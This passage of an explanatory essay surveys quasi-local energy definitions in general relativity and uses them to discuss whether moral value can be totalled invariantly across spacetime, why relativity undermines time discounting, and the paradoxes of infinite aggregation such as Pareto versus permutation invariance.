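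This solves the problem of the light flash. The surface already lies in flat spacetime, so it can serve as its own copy. The two integrals then cancel, and since no admissible choice gives a negative energy, the minimum is zero. For round spheres around a black hole without spin or charge, the Wang–Yau mass equals the Brown–York energy. It also has the right limits at infinity, and for very small spheres it recovers the energy density of matter.

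However, this definition makes the energy much harder to calculate. Finding the best copy means solving a complicated equation, and mathematicians have only proved that it has a solution for very large and very small surfaces. The definition also breaks down in strong gravity. Zhao, Andersson and Yau (2024), in *Strong field behavior of Wang-Yau quasi-local energy*, proved that the energy grows without limit as a surface approaches a horizon that has no copy in ordinary flat space. One example is the horizon of a black hole that spins at more than about 87 per cent of the maximum.

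### Proposals since 2023

Much recent work extends these definitions to surfaces that they could not handle. The Wang–Yau mass does not apply inside a horizon, so Zhao, Yau and Andersson proposed a version that does. For a black hole without spin or charge it is

E(r) = r(1 + √(2M/r − 1)) for r ≤ 2M.

This energy matches the Brown–York value of 2M at the horizon, rises to about 2.41M at r = 1.71M, and falls to zero at the centre. But for horizons that have no copy in flat space, the energy tends to plus infinity approaching the horizon from outside and minus infinity approaching it from inside.

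Frenck and colleagues wanted a mass for surfaces with holes, such as the surface of a ring. They consider every possible filling of the surface whose scalar curvature stays above a chosen bound, rather than a copy of the surface in flat space. In the simplest case, scalar curvature is proportional to energy density. They proved that, for a wide class of surfaces, the total mean curvature of such fillings has an upper limit. Their mass is this limit minus the actual total, so it can't be negative. For spheres that curve outwards everywhere, it agrees with the Brown–York energy, up to a constant factor.

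Mondal and Yau (2024) define another quasi-local energy in *A New Conformal Quasi-Local Energy in General Relativity*, using the fact that flat spacetime looks the same when all lengths and times grow by the same factor. They also mention a new definition by John Lott based on spinors, the mathematical objects that describe electrons.

Even the older definitions still lack some proofs. Earlier proofs that the energy is never negative extended the region to infinity and then used the theorem that the ADM mass is never negative. Richard Schoen asked for a proof that uses only the region itself. Mondal and Yau gave one in a 2026 paper for a class of regions close to flat in a precise sense.

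The expansion of the universe raises a different problem: the reference should perhaps not be flat spacetime at all. Avalos, Ling and Piubello (2025), in *On energy and its positivity in spacetimes*, compare the surface with a copy in de Sitter space, which is empty and expands exponentially. It has a symmetry that acts as a shift in time only within a certain distance, the cosmological horizon. This is why they define energy for finite regions instead of taking a limit at infinity. With λ for the expansion rate, the horizon lies at a distance of 1/λ, or roughly 17 billion light-years at the measured density of dark energy. For a region that expands at the same rate as the reference, the energy is

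E_λ = (1/8π) ∮ (√(k₀² − 4λ²) − √(k² − 4λ²)) dA.

They proved that the quasi-local mass is never negative if λ is small compared with the curvature of the surface, as it is for stars, black holes and other astronomical objects. They conjectured that the mass is never negative for any suitable surface within the horizon.

Ling and Piubello (2026), in *A note on Positivity and Rigidity for an Expanding Quasi-Local Energy*, showed that the conjecture is false. Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model, suggested the counterexample, and Ling and Piubello proved that it works. It is a ball of radius 1 whose geometry differs from flat space by a small amount ε. To leading order its energy is

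E_λ = 2(1 − 4λ²) ε² / 5(1 − λ²)^{3/2}.

Without expansion, this equals the Brown–York energy, 0.4ε². It changes sign at λ = ½, when the ball reaches halfway to the horizon, and is about −2.9ε² at λ = 0.8. The space inside the ball has the same shape throughout, and only its expansion and the reference change.

### Parts, wholes and reference points

Energies of separate regions need not add up to the energy of the whole. Pook-Kolb and colleagues simulated two black holes that start at rest and then collide. The starting state has two parameters m_A and m_B and a separation d. Its total ADM mass is m_A + m_B, but the masses of the individual holes are

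M_A = m_A + m_A m_B/2d and M_B = m_B + m_A m_B/2d.

If both parameters are 10 and the separation is 100, each hole has a mass of 10.5, but the pair has a mass of 20 instead of 21. The missing unit is the binding energy, the energy needed to pull the holes apart, which equals m_A m_B/d, as in Newton's theory. A better definition of regional mass should not remove this gap, because a distant planet would orbit the pair as it would a single object of mass 20.

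Unlike quasi-local mass, an integral of value density is additive. If one valley contains 3 units of happiness over some period and the next contains 5, the two together contain 8. In physics, gravitational attraction between the parts explains why the total differs from the sum. Anyone who wants a regional utility with something like binding energy has to explain where the extra or missing value comes from.

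None of these constructions defines a regional utility by itself, because they compute an energy from the geometry of a surface, and that geometry carries almost no information about well-being. Two towns with the same buildings and the same number of people have almost the same gravitational field, even if one town is happy and the other is miserable. A theory that gives value a density also doesn't need surfaces, since it can add up the value inside a region directly. It would also add value over a period of history, while a quasi-local mass describes the inside of a surface at one time.

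The disagreement between definitions matters to anyone who doubts that value has a density and hopes to define regional totals another way. Physicists can check their proposals independently, because far from an isolated system every good definition must give the mass that determines the orbits. Even so, the candidates differ by a factor of two at the horizon of the simplest black hole. A regional utility would have no such check, so its requirements would have to come from ethics or from the agent's own preferences.

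The Brown–York, Liu–Yau and Wang–Yau definitions also all subtract a reference, the region's flat counterpart. Avalos and colleagues note that different copies in de Sitter space give different energies. A utility function could likewise measure a region against an empty one, or against the same region had the agent done nothing. Suppose a valley would have contained 3 units of happiness without a new hospital and contains 5 with it. Its score is 5 against an empty valley and 2 against inaction. If the reference stays fixed, it cancels when we compare two plans for the same valley, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

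## The case for a total that all observers agree on

Integrating a value density over spacetime gives every observer the same total. Readers of *Utilitarianism and Relativity Realism* proposed such a total to resolve the paradox of the two implants.

### The implant paradox

The paradox assumes that when the wearers lie side by side and the bursts cancel, the world would be better if the discomfort started ten minutes later. On the two passing ships, each implant starts after ten minutes of its own ship's time, and each crew finds the other's clocks running at half speed. The crew with the euphoria implant dates the first discomfort on the other ship to minute 20, ten minutes after the first euphoria, and concludes that the agent should switch both implants on. The other crew dates the first euphoria to minute 20 and concludes that the agent should leave them off. The conflict remains even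 if each implant fires only once, so that both crews count one burst of each kind and disagree only about the dates.

The author defends the premise by imagining a universe that lasts forever. Without the premise, a permanent improvement in human welfare there would be no better if it began now than if it began in ten centuries. The author therefore gives up the idea that all observers' dates are equally good. Every prediction of special relativity also follows from a theory with one true state of rest, in which moving clocks slow down and moving rulers shrink by exactly the amounts that make that state undetectable. No experiment can decide between the two theories, so the author chooses between them on ethical grounds.

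One reader objected that moral philosophy cannot teach anyone physics. Another replied that it can in principle, because if you are confident that a physical theory implies a moral claim and that the claim is false, you should become less confident in the theory. But a hidden state of rest that no experiment can find would not help the agent at the switch, who still could not tell which burst really comes first and so would not know whether to switch the implants on.

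The author also considers lasting experiences. Suppose each implant works for five minutes by its wearer's clock. The crew with the euphoria implant finds that the discomfort on the other ship lasts ten minutes. If every minute counts in full, this crew gets a total of 5 − 10 = −5, and the other crew gets 10 − 5 = +5. Alternatively, slowed-down discomfort could count as diluted, so that ten minutes of it contain only five minutes' worth. This gives both crews a total of zero and leaves only their disagreement about dates, though the author thinks it leads back to the original paradox.

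### Adding along worldlines

Diluting slowed-down experience amounts to timing each person's experience by that person's own clock, as several readers suggested. Let uᵢ be the value that person i enjoys per unit of proper time. The total is

U = Σᵢ ∫ uᵢ dτᵢ

where the integral runs along the person's worldline from birth to death. Observers may date a birthday differently, but they agree on how old the person is. *Special Relativity and the Lapse of Time*, a philosophical chapter, makes a similar point about the passage of time in general. Those who use relativity to deny that time objectively passes, it argues, overlook that proper time tracks the passage and is invariant.

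For example, one twin stays at home for ten years while the other flies to a star 4 light-years away and back at 80 per cent of the speed of light. A clock that moves at a fraction w of the speed of light relative to an observer runs at the rate √(1 − w²), which is 0.6 here, so the traveller ages 6 years. If each twin enjoys one unit of happiness per year of their own life, the total is 10 + 6 = 16.

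For an observer who flies alongside the outbound ship and never turns round, the twin at home moves at 0.8 times the speed of light throughout, while the traveller is at rest on the way out and then returns at about 0.976 times the speed of light.

| Stretch of life | For the twin at home | For the outbound observer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years at home | 10 years at rate 1 | 16.67 years at rate 0.6 | 10 |
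| Trip out | 5 years at rate 0.6 | 3 years at rate 1 | 3 |
| Trip back | 5 years at rate 0.6 | 13.67 years at rate 0.22 | 3 |
| Total | | | 16 |

The two observers disagree about every duration and every rate, but the products are the same in each row.

One reader suspected that this sum equals the integral of a happiness density over spacetime. It does, if the density is

v(x) = Σᵢ ∫ uᵢ(τ) δ⁴(x − xᵢ(τ)) / √−g dτ

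where xᵢ(τ) is the event at which person i's clock reads τ, and δ⁴ is the Dirac delta function, an infinitely narrow spike whose integral is 1. When one integrates v with the invariant volume element, the factors of √−g cancel, and each spike contributes 1:

∫ v √−g d⁴x = Σᵢ ∫ uᵢ(τ) [∫ δ⁴(x − xᵢ(τ)) d⁴x] dτ = Σᵢ ∫ uᵢ dτᵢ.

The reader's formula used the observer's time t instead of τ, so in flat spacetime it needs an extra factor of √(1 − w²). Without that factor, the twin at home would calculate that the trip out contributes 5 units, while the outbound observer would calculate 3.

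This derivation does not require flat spacetime. Suppose one twin hovers near a black hole of mass M, at radius 4M, while the other spends ten years far away. The hovering clock runs at √(1 − 2M/r), or about 0.71 of the distant rate, so the hovering twin contributes 7.1 units and the distant twin contributes 10. The derivation does not depend on this spacetime's symmetry in time. A twin who flew through a collision of two black holes, where that symmetry is absent, would also have a definite age at the end.

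### Why value can have a total where energy has none

Unlike energy density, value density does not depend on the observer's motion. A fleet of ships might carry 100 people per cubic kilometre, each of whom enjoys one unit of happiness per year. An observer who passes at 80 per cent of the speed of light measures the fleet at 60 per cent of its length, with about 167 people per cubic kilometre. Each of them ages only 0.6 years for every year on the observer's clock. Since 167 × 0.6 = 100, the people aboard and the observer both measure 100 units of happiness per cubic kilometre per year.

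The fleet's energy density does change. For the passing observer, each cubic kilometre contains 1.67 times as many ships, and each ship has 1.67 times as much energy because it is moving, so the energy density is about 2.8 times as high.

Value density is a scalar, a single number that all observers agree on at each event, while energy density is one component of the stress-energy tensor. Adding up energy therefore requires choosing a slice and a time direction. The total of value needs neither, because it covers a four-dimensional region and a scalar has no direction.

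Edgeworth thought action was the better comparison, and it has the same form as the total of value. The action of a free particle of mass m is −m∫dτ, and the total for a person with a constant level of happiness is the same integral with the happiness level in place of −m. A particle's path can have a definite action even in a spacetime that has no total energy. This answers the sceptic's argument from energy, at least for anyone who accepts that value has a density.

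One can still add value slice by slice. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) writes the total utility of a world as an integral over spherical shells,

∫ ρ(r) 4πr² dr

where ρ(r) is the average density of utility at distance r. It also notes that special and general relativity raise further problems for such sums. The integral covers space at one time, so observers who slice spacetime differently will get different values. To extend it to all of spacetime, one multiplies the density on each slice by the proper time between that slice and the next, which can vary from place to place, and then adds up the slices. Every foliation gives the same grand total, provided that the good and the bad each have a finite sum. In an infinite universe they may not, and invariance does nothing to make them finite.

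Observers still share no total "so far", but they agree on totals for regions defined without a "now". One reader suggested comparing the two ships only when a signal from one can reach the other. Half an hour after the ships pass, the crew with the euphoria implant has counted 1,200 bursts on board. The latest signal to reach this crew left the other ship at about minute 8, before the discomfort began. All observers agree that the events that could have sent it a signal by the half-hour mark total +1,200. Likewise, the total for the other crew is −1,200, which does not conflict with the first because it covers a different region.

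### Why relativity reverses discounting by date

The total U gives equal experiences equal weight whenever they happen. Many economists instead discount later benefits, even when nothing else differs. According to *Infinite Ethics and the Social Discount Rate* (2025), a University of Edinburgh dissertation, economists commonly set this discount rate at about 2 per cent a year, while philosophers almost unanimously favour zero.

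The usual method is exponential discounting, in which a good at time t has the weight e^(−δt), where δ is the discount rate. This looks impartial, because the choice of year zero doesn't affect how benefits compare. At 2 per cent, a benefit in 2050 is worth about 82 per cent of an equal benefit in 2040, no matter who compares them or when. In Newtonian physics, everyone who used the same rate would rank all benefits the same way.

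In relativity they would not. Suppose an agent can provide only one of two equal goods. One occurs here at t = 0 and the other occurs 4 light-years away at t = 1 year. An observer who moves at speed w towards the distant good assigns it the time

t′ = γ(t − wx), with γ = 1/√(1 − w²).

At half the speed of light, γ is about 1.15, so t′ = 1.15 × (1 − 2) = −1.15 years. The nearby good still has t′ = 0, so for this observer the distant good comes first. At a discount rate of 2 per cent a year, an observer at rest gives the distant good 98 per cent of the weight of the nearby one and chooses the nearby one, while the moving observer gives it 102 per cent and chooses the distant one. They use the same rule and rate, and neither is wrong about the facts.

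The two observers do not even agree on whether the moving one is discounting only for time. In the coordinates of the observer at rest, the moving observer's weights are

e^(−δt′) = e^(−δγt) · e^(δγwx).

The economist Tyler Cowen (2007) argues in *Caring about the Distant Future* that we should no more discount well-being for its distance in time than for its location in space. If some people discount only for time, observers moving relative to them will describe them as discounting partly for place. For example, such an observer could describe them as applying a discount of about 2.3 per cent per year and a bonus of about 1.2 per cent for every light-year in the direction of motion.

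Cowen also describes astronauts who travel at nearly the speed of light and return to Earth millions of years later, having hardly aged. He asks whether discounting would justify leaving out the fuel they need to land safely. For simplicity, suppose the trip takes 500 years on Earth and 5 on board. Cowen calculates that at a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, one benefit now is worth more than 39 billion equal benefits in 500 years. The astronauts' lives at landing therefore count for almost nothing if we discount by Earth's calendar, but keep about 78 per cent of their weight if we discount by the ship's clock. Discounting by each person's own clock would make an astronaut count about 30 billion times as much as an equally happy passer-by at the landing site.

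Two goods are enough to produce the reversal, so it does not depend on infinity. Wilkinson notes that it affects any theory sensitive to when value occurs, including the philosopher Larry Temkin's view about how well-being should be distributed over time. The effect is negligible for decisions about this planet, because two people on opposite sides of the Earth disagree by less than a millionth of a second about what is happening now. The argument therefore gives no practical reason to change the discount rate in a climate model.

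### Can discounting be repaired?

A defender of discounting could let everyone discount in their own frame, just as many people think parents owe more to their own children. Wilkinson allows that an agent's situation may affect which acts are right, but objects that it cannot affect which outcome is better. Otherwise an agent could make a worse outcome better by speeding up. Even people who never leave the Earth would have to keep changing how they rank outcomes. The Earth's orbit changes its velocity by about 60 kilometres per second over half a year, which shifts the date that counts as "now" in the Andromeda galaxy by about 400 years. At a discount rate of 2 per cent a year, the weight of an event there, relative to events on Earth, would change by a factor of several thousand in those six months.

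Another repair discounts by the invariant interval from here and now instead of by time. The star Polaris is about 440 light-years away, so the interval between Earth in 2024 and Polaris in 2464 is zero. *Moral relativity*, a tongue-in-cheek post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that events at Polaris in that year would count as much as events on Earth today, however steeply we discount the Earth's own future. The rule would make it a priority to send fast starships to rescue aliens at the edge of our future light cone. Tarsney and Wilkinson list exponential discounting among the strategies for avoiding infinite totals, but the interval version loses this advantage because, in flat spacetime, an infinite volume of our causal future lies within an interval of one year from here and now, close to the edge of the light cone.

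One reader of the implant essay would average over all reference frames, giving more weight to those with a short description. This gives a single ranking but does not treat observers equally, because frames can move at speeds arbitrarily close to that of light, and no set of weights that adds up to 1 can treat them all alike. Which frames get more weight would also depend on the language used to describe them.

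The cosmic foliation, which dates events by the time since the Big Bang on clocks that move with the expansion, is a better candidate. Observers who discounted by this date would all get the same ranking. Astronomers can identify the motion of these clocks from the microwave background, whereas the state of rest in the implant essay is hidden. So relativity rules out only a universal date that comes from the laws of physics alone. A defender would still have to explain why the average motion of galaxies should determine how much a person's suffering matters. They would also have to decide how to smooth out the clumps of matter in the universe to make the date exact.

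Discounting for risk does not require a universal date. One reader of the implant essay suggested that people prefer a cure for cancer now because predictions become less reliable with time. If the astronauts face a 1 per cent risk of death for each year they spend on board, they have about a 95 per cent chance of surviving the five-year trip, and all observers agree on that probability. Cowen accepts discounting for risk but sees no reason to discount for time as well.

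*Infinite Ethics and the Social Discount Rate* defends discounting on different grounds. It argues that every theory that can compare infinite worlds already depends on the order in which one adds up value, and that no alternative works better than discounting. This weakens the objection that when a person lives is morally arbitrary. But the dissertation takes no position on whether to discount by time, place or something else, so it leaves the choice of observer open. In *Population ethics in an infinite universe*, Pivato (2023) allows an individual to discount by proper time along their own path, but finds this unsuitable for ranking outcomes independently of the observer.

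### Clock time or felt time

Even if all observers agree on how long an experience lasts by the person's own clock, that may not be the right measure of how much experience there is. An hour can feel long or short, and a simulated mind could run thousands of times faster than a brain. One can include this in the total with a factor sᵢ, the felt time that passes per unit of proper time:

U = Σᵢ ∫ uᵢ sᵢ dτᵢ.

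If only clock time matters, sᵢ can be set to 1. If felt time matters, the total is still invariant, because sᵢ compares the speed of a person's mental processes with a clock on the same worldline. Suppose the travelling twin is a simulated mind that runs at half the normal speed. The twins' total is then 16 by clock time and 13 by felt time, and all observers agree on both figures.

Most people who discuss the question favour felt time. One reader of the implant essay pointed out that if clock time counted, the operators of a simulated world could improve it by slowing the computer whenever its inhabitants were happy, even though the inhabitants would notice no difference.

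In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), Andreas Mogensen argues that well-being should be measured over clock time, which he identifies with proper time, rather than felt time. He imagines that the brain activity of a woman, Simone, is recorded throughout her life. After her death, others run conscious simulations of that life, one in less than an hour and another over decades. Many people conclude that the runs contain the same amount of well-being because they feel the same from the inside. Mogensen replies that this comparison presupposes a way of matching moments in one run with moments in the other. If we match the moments by clock time, the runs feel very different. Matching them by felt time already assumes that felt time is what counts.

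Allowing any matching leads to a worse result. Mogensen imagines a mind with almost no memory that feels a constant pain for one second, and compares it with the same mind in the same pain for two seconds. If we match each moment t of the short pain with the moment 2t of the long one, the two moments in each pair feel the same, even though the longer pain seems worse overall.

He also argues that the leading theories of felt duration make it look unimportant. On one theory, time seems to slow down in an accident because thoughts speed up relative to outside events, but racing thoughts do not in themselves make a pain worse. On another, experience comes in frames, like a film, and time seems slower when there are more frames per second. More frames could make a pain worse if the mind is unconscious between frames and the extra frames reduce the gaps. But if frames and gaps normally last equally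 long, closing the gaps completely can at most double the pain, and the pain would then be worse because it filled more clock time.

*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a thesis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, also rejects the frame theory but defends felt time. Its author imagines waking up in an arcade and learning that their life so far was a game that took a few minutes, and finds it hard to believe that such a life counted for only those few minutes. The author also would not trade one second of agony for half a second of the same agony that felt like a million years. Against Mogensen, the author suggests that speeding up some thoughts feels like a racing mind, while speeding up the thoughts that make up the person makes the world seem to move in slow motion.

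Felt time would be harder to measure than clock time. Humans see a flickering light as steady above about 60 flashes per second, but the pied flycatcher, a small songbird, sees the flicker up to about 146. If this threshold measured felt time, a year of the bird's life would count as about 2.4 human years. Mogensen doubts that speed of thought provides a common unit for minds as different as these.

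## Why the total fails to be a number in an infinite universe

A sum over spacetime can be the same for every observer and still have no value. To integrate a value density v, one adds up the good and the bad separately and then subtracts:

U = U⁺ − U⁻, with U⁺ = ∫ max(v, 0) √−g d⁴x and U⁻ = ∫ max(−v, 0) √−g d⁴x.

All observers agree on both parts. If both are finite, the total is their difference. If only one is infinite, the total is plus or minus infinity. If both are infinite, ∞ − ∞ is undefined, so there is no total for any observer.

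### The order of addition

Suppose that planets lie along an endless line, numbered by the integers. Over its whole history, each planet with a positive number contributes +1, each planet with a negative number contributes −1, and planet 0 contributes nothing. Adding from −N to N gives 0, however large N is. Adding from −N to N + 7 gives 7, and adding from −N to 2N gives N, which grows without limit, even though all three methods eventually count every planet.

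If we add up utility by counting outwards from home, the total depends on which planet we start from. For someone on planet c, with c positive, the stretch from c − N to c + N contains N + c good planets and N − c bad ones once N is larger than c, so the sum is 2c. Astronomers on planets 3 and 10 would get 6 and 20, although they agree about the value of every planet.

The order can matter even if the contributions shrink towards zero. The series 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + … adds up to about 0.69. Rearranging the same terms so that two negative ones follow each positive one gives 1 − ½ − ¼ + ⅓ − ⅙ − ⅛ + …, which adds up to about 0.35. Such a series converges conditionally. A series converges unconditionally if every order gives the same finite sum, which happens exactly when the positive terms and the negative terms each have a finite sum.

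### Infinitarian paralysis

Bostrom calls a world canonically infinite if, for some fixed ε > 0, it contains infinitely many things worth at least ε and infinitely many worth −ε or less. Our universe may well be like this. Human acts have finite effects, so they don't change the infinite amounts of good and bad in the world. If only these amounts matter, causing a famine is no worse than ending one. Bostrom calls this infinitarian paralysis.

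The argument holds even if the universe only might be infinite. A 1 per cent chance that it is makes the expected amounts of good and bad both infinite, whatever anyone does. Replacing happiness with knowledge, virtue or satisfied preferences does not help, since an infinite universe would contain infinitely many instances of those too. Average utilitarians face the same problem, because rescuing five people among N raises the average by at most a fixed multiple of 5/N, which shrinks to zero as N grows. Theories that combine general welfare with special duties keep the duties, but the welfare part no longer guides any choice.

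A similar problem arises in Pascal's wager, where an infinite reward in heaven seems to outweigh any earthly loss. Bostrom notes that a person can avoid the wager's conclusion by denying that they want heaven infinitely much. Someone who thinks a world's value is the sum of the values of its parts can't give this reply, because infinitely many parts each worth at least ε have an infinite sum.

The paralysis comes from comparing totals, but some outcomes can be compared without them. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation*, describes an agent who can rescue either one person or five others, while infinitely many people elsewhere live good lives in either case. Both totals are infinite. But if we subtract one outcome from the other person by person, everyone elsewhere contributes zero, and rescuing the five is better by 5 − 1 = 4. This suggests looking for a way to rank outcomes without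 totals.

### Pareto against permutation invariance

Two principles seem obvious for such a ranking. The Pareto principle holds that an outcome is better if some people are better off and no one is worse off. Permutation invariance holds that rearranging the same amounts of value among people leaves an outcome equally good. The plain sum satisfies both principles in a finite population, but no ranking can satisfy both in an infinite one.

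We can prove this by numbering the people 1, 2, 3 and so on. In outcome A, everyone with an even number has well-being 1 and everyone else has 0. In outcome B, everyone whose number is a multiple of four has well-being 1 and everyone else has 0.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |
| Outcome B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | … |

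One can turn B into A by moving values between people. The value of person 4k goes to person 2k, so the ones from 4, 8, 12, … land on 2, 4, 6, …. The zeros of persons 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 9, … go, in that order, to persons 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, …. Every value moves to exactly one person, and every person receives exactly one value, so by permutation invariance A and B are equally good. But persons 2, 6, 10, … are better off in A than in B, and no one is worse off, so by the Pareto principle A is better, which contradicts permutation invariance.

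Philosophers disagree about whether to give up Pareto or permutation invariance. *Infinite Utilitarianism: More Is Always Better* defends a weak form of Pareto against Hamkins and Montero, who consider it implausible in the infinite case. *infinite ethics comparisons*, a post on the Alignment Forum, illustrates a drawback of full permutation invariance. In one world, every second person has well-being 1. In another, only persons 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on do. Among the first 1,000 people, 500 are well off in the first world and 44 in the second, yet full permutation invariance treats the two worlds as equally good because they are rearrangements of each other.

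Wilkinson argues that impartiality does not require indifference between A and B. Impartiality requires treating equally large groups of beneficiaries alike, so what it requires depends on what "equally large" means. If two groups are the same size whenever their members can be paired off, the even numbers and the multiples of four are equally numerous. But we could also call a group larger if it contains the other group plus additional members, or if its members occur more densely along the line. By either standard, more people benefit in A than in B.

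### Rankings without a number or a formula

Most economists keep Pareto and weaken the other principle to finite anonymity, which requires indifference only when finitely many people trade places. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some complete ranking satisfies both principles. But Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no utility function, which would assign a real number to each infinite outcome, can satisfy both.

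Two levels of well-being, 0 and 1, are enough for a proof. Let q₁, q₂, q₃, … be a list of all the fractions between 0 and 1. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the outcome in which person n has well-being 1 if qₙ is less than r, and 0 otherwise. Let y(r) be the same outcome, except that one more person has well-being 1 instead of 0. By Pareto, y(r) gets a higher score than x(r), so the two scores are the endpoints of an interval on the number line.

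For any larger number s, infinitely many fractions lie between r and s, and the people who correspond to them have 1 in x(s) but 0 in x(r). At most one swap is needed to make the extra well-off person in y(r) one of them. The swap doesn't change the score, and x(s) is Pareto-better than the resulting outcome, so the interval for s lies entirely above the interval for r. The intervals for different real numbers between 0 and 1 therefore don't overlap, so each contains a different fraction. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions, so the scores cannot exist.

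*Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (2025) describes this as a failure of representation rather than of ranking, because outcomes can have a definite order even if no list of real numbers reproduces it.

A number can rank outcomes if it has to meet weaker requirements. In *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) require the number to rise, roughly, only when no one loses and all but finitely many people gain. They proved that a suitable function exists exactly when the possible levels of well-being contain no sequence ordered like the integers, without end in both directions. Whole-number levels from 0 to 10 meet this condition, but a continuous scale from 0 to 1 does not. For the levels from 0 to 10, one such function scores an outcome by the lowest level that infinitely many people have. This score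 stays the same however people are rearranged, but it does not rise when a million people are rescued, or when every second person on the line is rescued and the rest stay at 0.

A different drawback of Svensson's complete ranking is that no one can specify it. Suppose blocks of good years, worth 1 each, alternate with blocks of neutral years, and each block is twice as long as the one before. In one history, the good years are 1, 4–7, 16–31 and so on. In the other, they are 2–3, 8–15, 32–63 and so on. The first history leads by 5 to 2 after 7 years, the second leads by 10 to 5 after 15, the first leads by 21 to 10 after 31, and the lead keeps switching forever. A complete ranking has to rank these two histories, and infinitely many similar pairs, consistently.

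Svensson's proof relies on the axiom of choice, which guarantees that one can make infinitely many choices at once without giving a rule for making them. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, considered complete, transitive rankings of outcomes in which each generation's well-being can be any number from 0 to 1. The rankings had to satisfy finite anonymity and weak Pareto, under which an outcome is better if every generation gains. He showed that the standard axioms of set theory, together with a weaker choice axiom that suffices for nearly all of economics, are not enough to prove that such a ranking exists. Even with the full axiom of choice, no one can write down a formula for a ranking and prove that it meets the conditions.

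Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, proved a similar result for outcomes made up only of zeros and ones. He required the ranking to satisfy finite anonymity and to rank an outcome higher whenever infinitely many generations gain and none loses. His proof uses pairs of histories like the two above. An infinite list of dates defines each pair by fixing when the good years switch from one history to the other. For any list, one can reverse a complete ranking's verdict by deleting some of the dates. The ranking would therefore divide infinite lists of dates into two classes so that every list contains infinite sublists of both. Mathematicians call such a division a non-Ramsey set, and the standard axioms don't prove that one exists without a strong form of the axiom of choice. Lauwers concludes that we can know such a ranking exists but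 can never specify one.

Lauwers obtains a complete ranking from a free ultrafilter, a rule that selects, for any set of stages in the count, either that set or its complement as decisive. The selections must be consistent with one another, and no finite set of stages may be decisive. The first history is better than the second if the stages at which it leads form a decisive set. This rule would settle every comparison in which the lead keeps changing, but no one can describe a free ultrafilter explicitly.

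Zame also claimed that rankings of this kind leave almost all pairs of outcomes without a strict winner. In *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, Greinecker and Nielsen (2025) give a counterexample, a complete ranking that satisfies Pareto and finite anonymity and treats two outcomes as equal only if finitely many swaps between generations turn one into the other. If each generation's well-being in two outcomes is drawn at random, the probability of a tie is zero. Zame had shown that the set of pairs in which the first outcome wins contains no measurable set of positive size, and neither does the set in which the second wins. He then inferred the same for the two sets combined, which does not follow when the sets have no well-defined size. His other theorems still hold. A ranking can therefore be impartial between finitely many people and still be decisive, but nobody can apply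 such a ranking in practice.

### Better for every person or better at every place

The principles so far have applied to people or generations. Applying them to places and times instead can change the verdict in an infinite world. Cain illustrates the conflict with an expanding sphere of suffering. Suppose that immortal people are spread evenly through endless space, one per cubic light-year, and that all are happy except those inside a sphere, who suffer. The sphere's radius grows by one light-year every ten years. After 1,000 years, about 4 million people are suffering and infinitely many are happy, and the happy still infinitely outnumber the suffering at every later time. But the sphere eventually reaches everyone. A person 50 light-years from the centre has 500 good years followed by an eternity of bad ones.

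A sphere of happiness could instead grow in the same way through a universe of suffering. At every moment, the first universe has infinitely many happy people and finitely many unhappy ones, while the second has the reverse. Yet every person is better off in the second, where they suffer for a finite time and are then happy forever. *Infinite Spheres of Utility* (2006), a blog post in which one person a day moves between bliss and agony, concludes that the better scenario appears to be "both". One reader of *on infinite ethics*, an essay on LessWrong, considered it insane to prefer the growing sphere of happiness, since infinitely many people there are miserable at every moment.

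The conflict remains whichever "now" one chooses, because the sphere grows more slowly than light and so has a finite size at every moment for every observer. The conflict comes from the order of addition. In the first universe, adding up each life along its worldline first gives minus infinity for every life, while adding up all the people at each moment first gives plus infinity for every moment.

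Wilkinson describes a case in which the Pareto principle for places contradicts the one for people. Infinitely many dancers stand in a line, and only the odd-numbered ones enjoy themselves. In the first dance, they stand at every second position. In the second, they enjoy themselves just as much but stand at every fourth position, with more of the others in between. Every dancer is equally well off in both dances, so the dances are equally good by the principle for people. But positions 3, 7, 11 and so on contain less value in the second dance, and no position contains more, so the first dance is better by the principle for places.

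Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, sides with people, and Wilkinson sides with places. Jonsson (2021), in *Infinite Utility: Counterparts and Ultimate Locations*, proposes a third option, "people at times". On this view, what matters is how well off the person born at a given time is, whoever that person is. Jonsson argues that this ranks many worlds that a person-by-person comparison leaves unranked.

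### The most complete ranking that ignores position

Under finite anonymity, rearranging finitely many people makes no difference to how good an outcome is, but a ranking can still depend on the order in which people are listed. Relative anonymity is a fuller kind of impartiality. It requires that if outcome A is at least as good as outcome B, this stays true when the people in both outcomes are rearranged in the same way. Goodman and Lederman (2024) adopt this principle in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* and call it Permutation Invariance. It is weaker than the requirement that every rearrangement leave an outcome equally good.

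Relative anonymity is compatible with Pareto, but Askell showed that no complete ranking satisfies both. Take two infinite groups with no members in common. In outcome w only the first group has well-being 1, and in outcome v only the second does. Exchanging the groups turns w into v and v into w, so if either were better, the other would be better too. A complete ranking must therefore call them equally good. Now lower one member of the first group from 1 to 0. By Pareto, the new outcome is worse than w, and hence worse than v. But infinitely many people still have 1 in the new outcome, and they can be exchanged with those who have 1 in v. By the same argument, the new outcome must be as good as v, which is a contradiction. A ranking that satisfies both principles must therefore leave w and v unranked.

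Goodman and Lederman asked how much a ranking can still compare. If well-being is either 0 or 1, their answer is the Counting Order. Under this order, outcome w is at least as good as outcome v if finitely many people are well off only in v, and at least as many are well off only in w. This ranks rescuing five people above rescuing one, and outcome A above outcome B in the proof about even numbers. Any ranking that also compares other pairs violates Pareto or relative anonymity.

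If well-being can be any whole number, within some finite bound for each outcome, the corresponding ranking is the Sum Order. Outcome w is at least as good as v if the differences

Σ (wᵢ − vᵢ)

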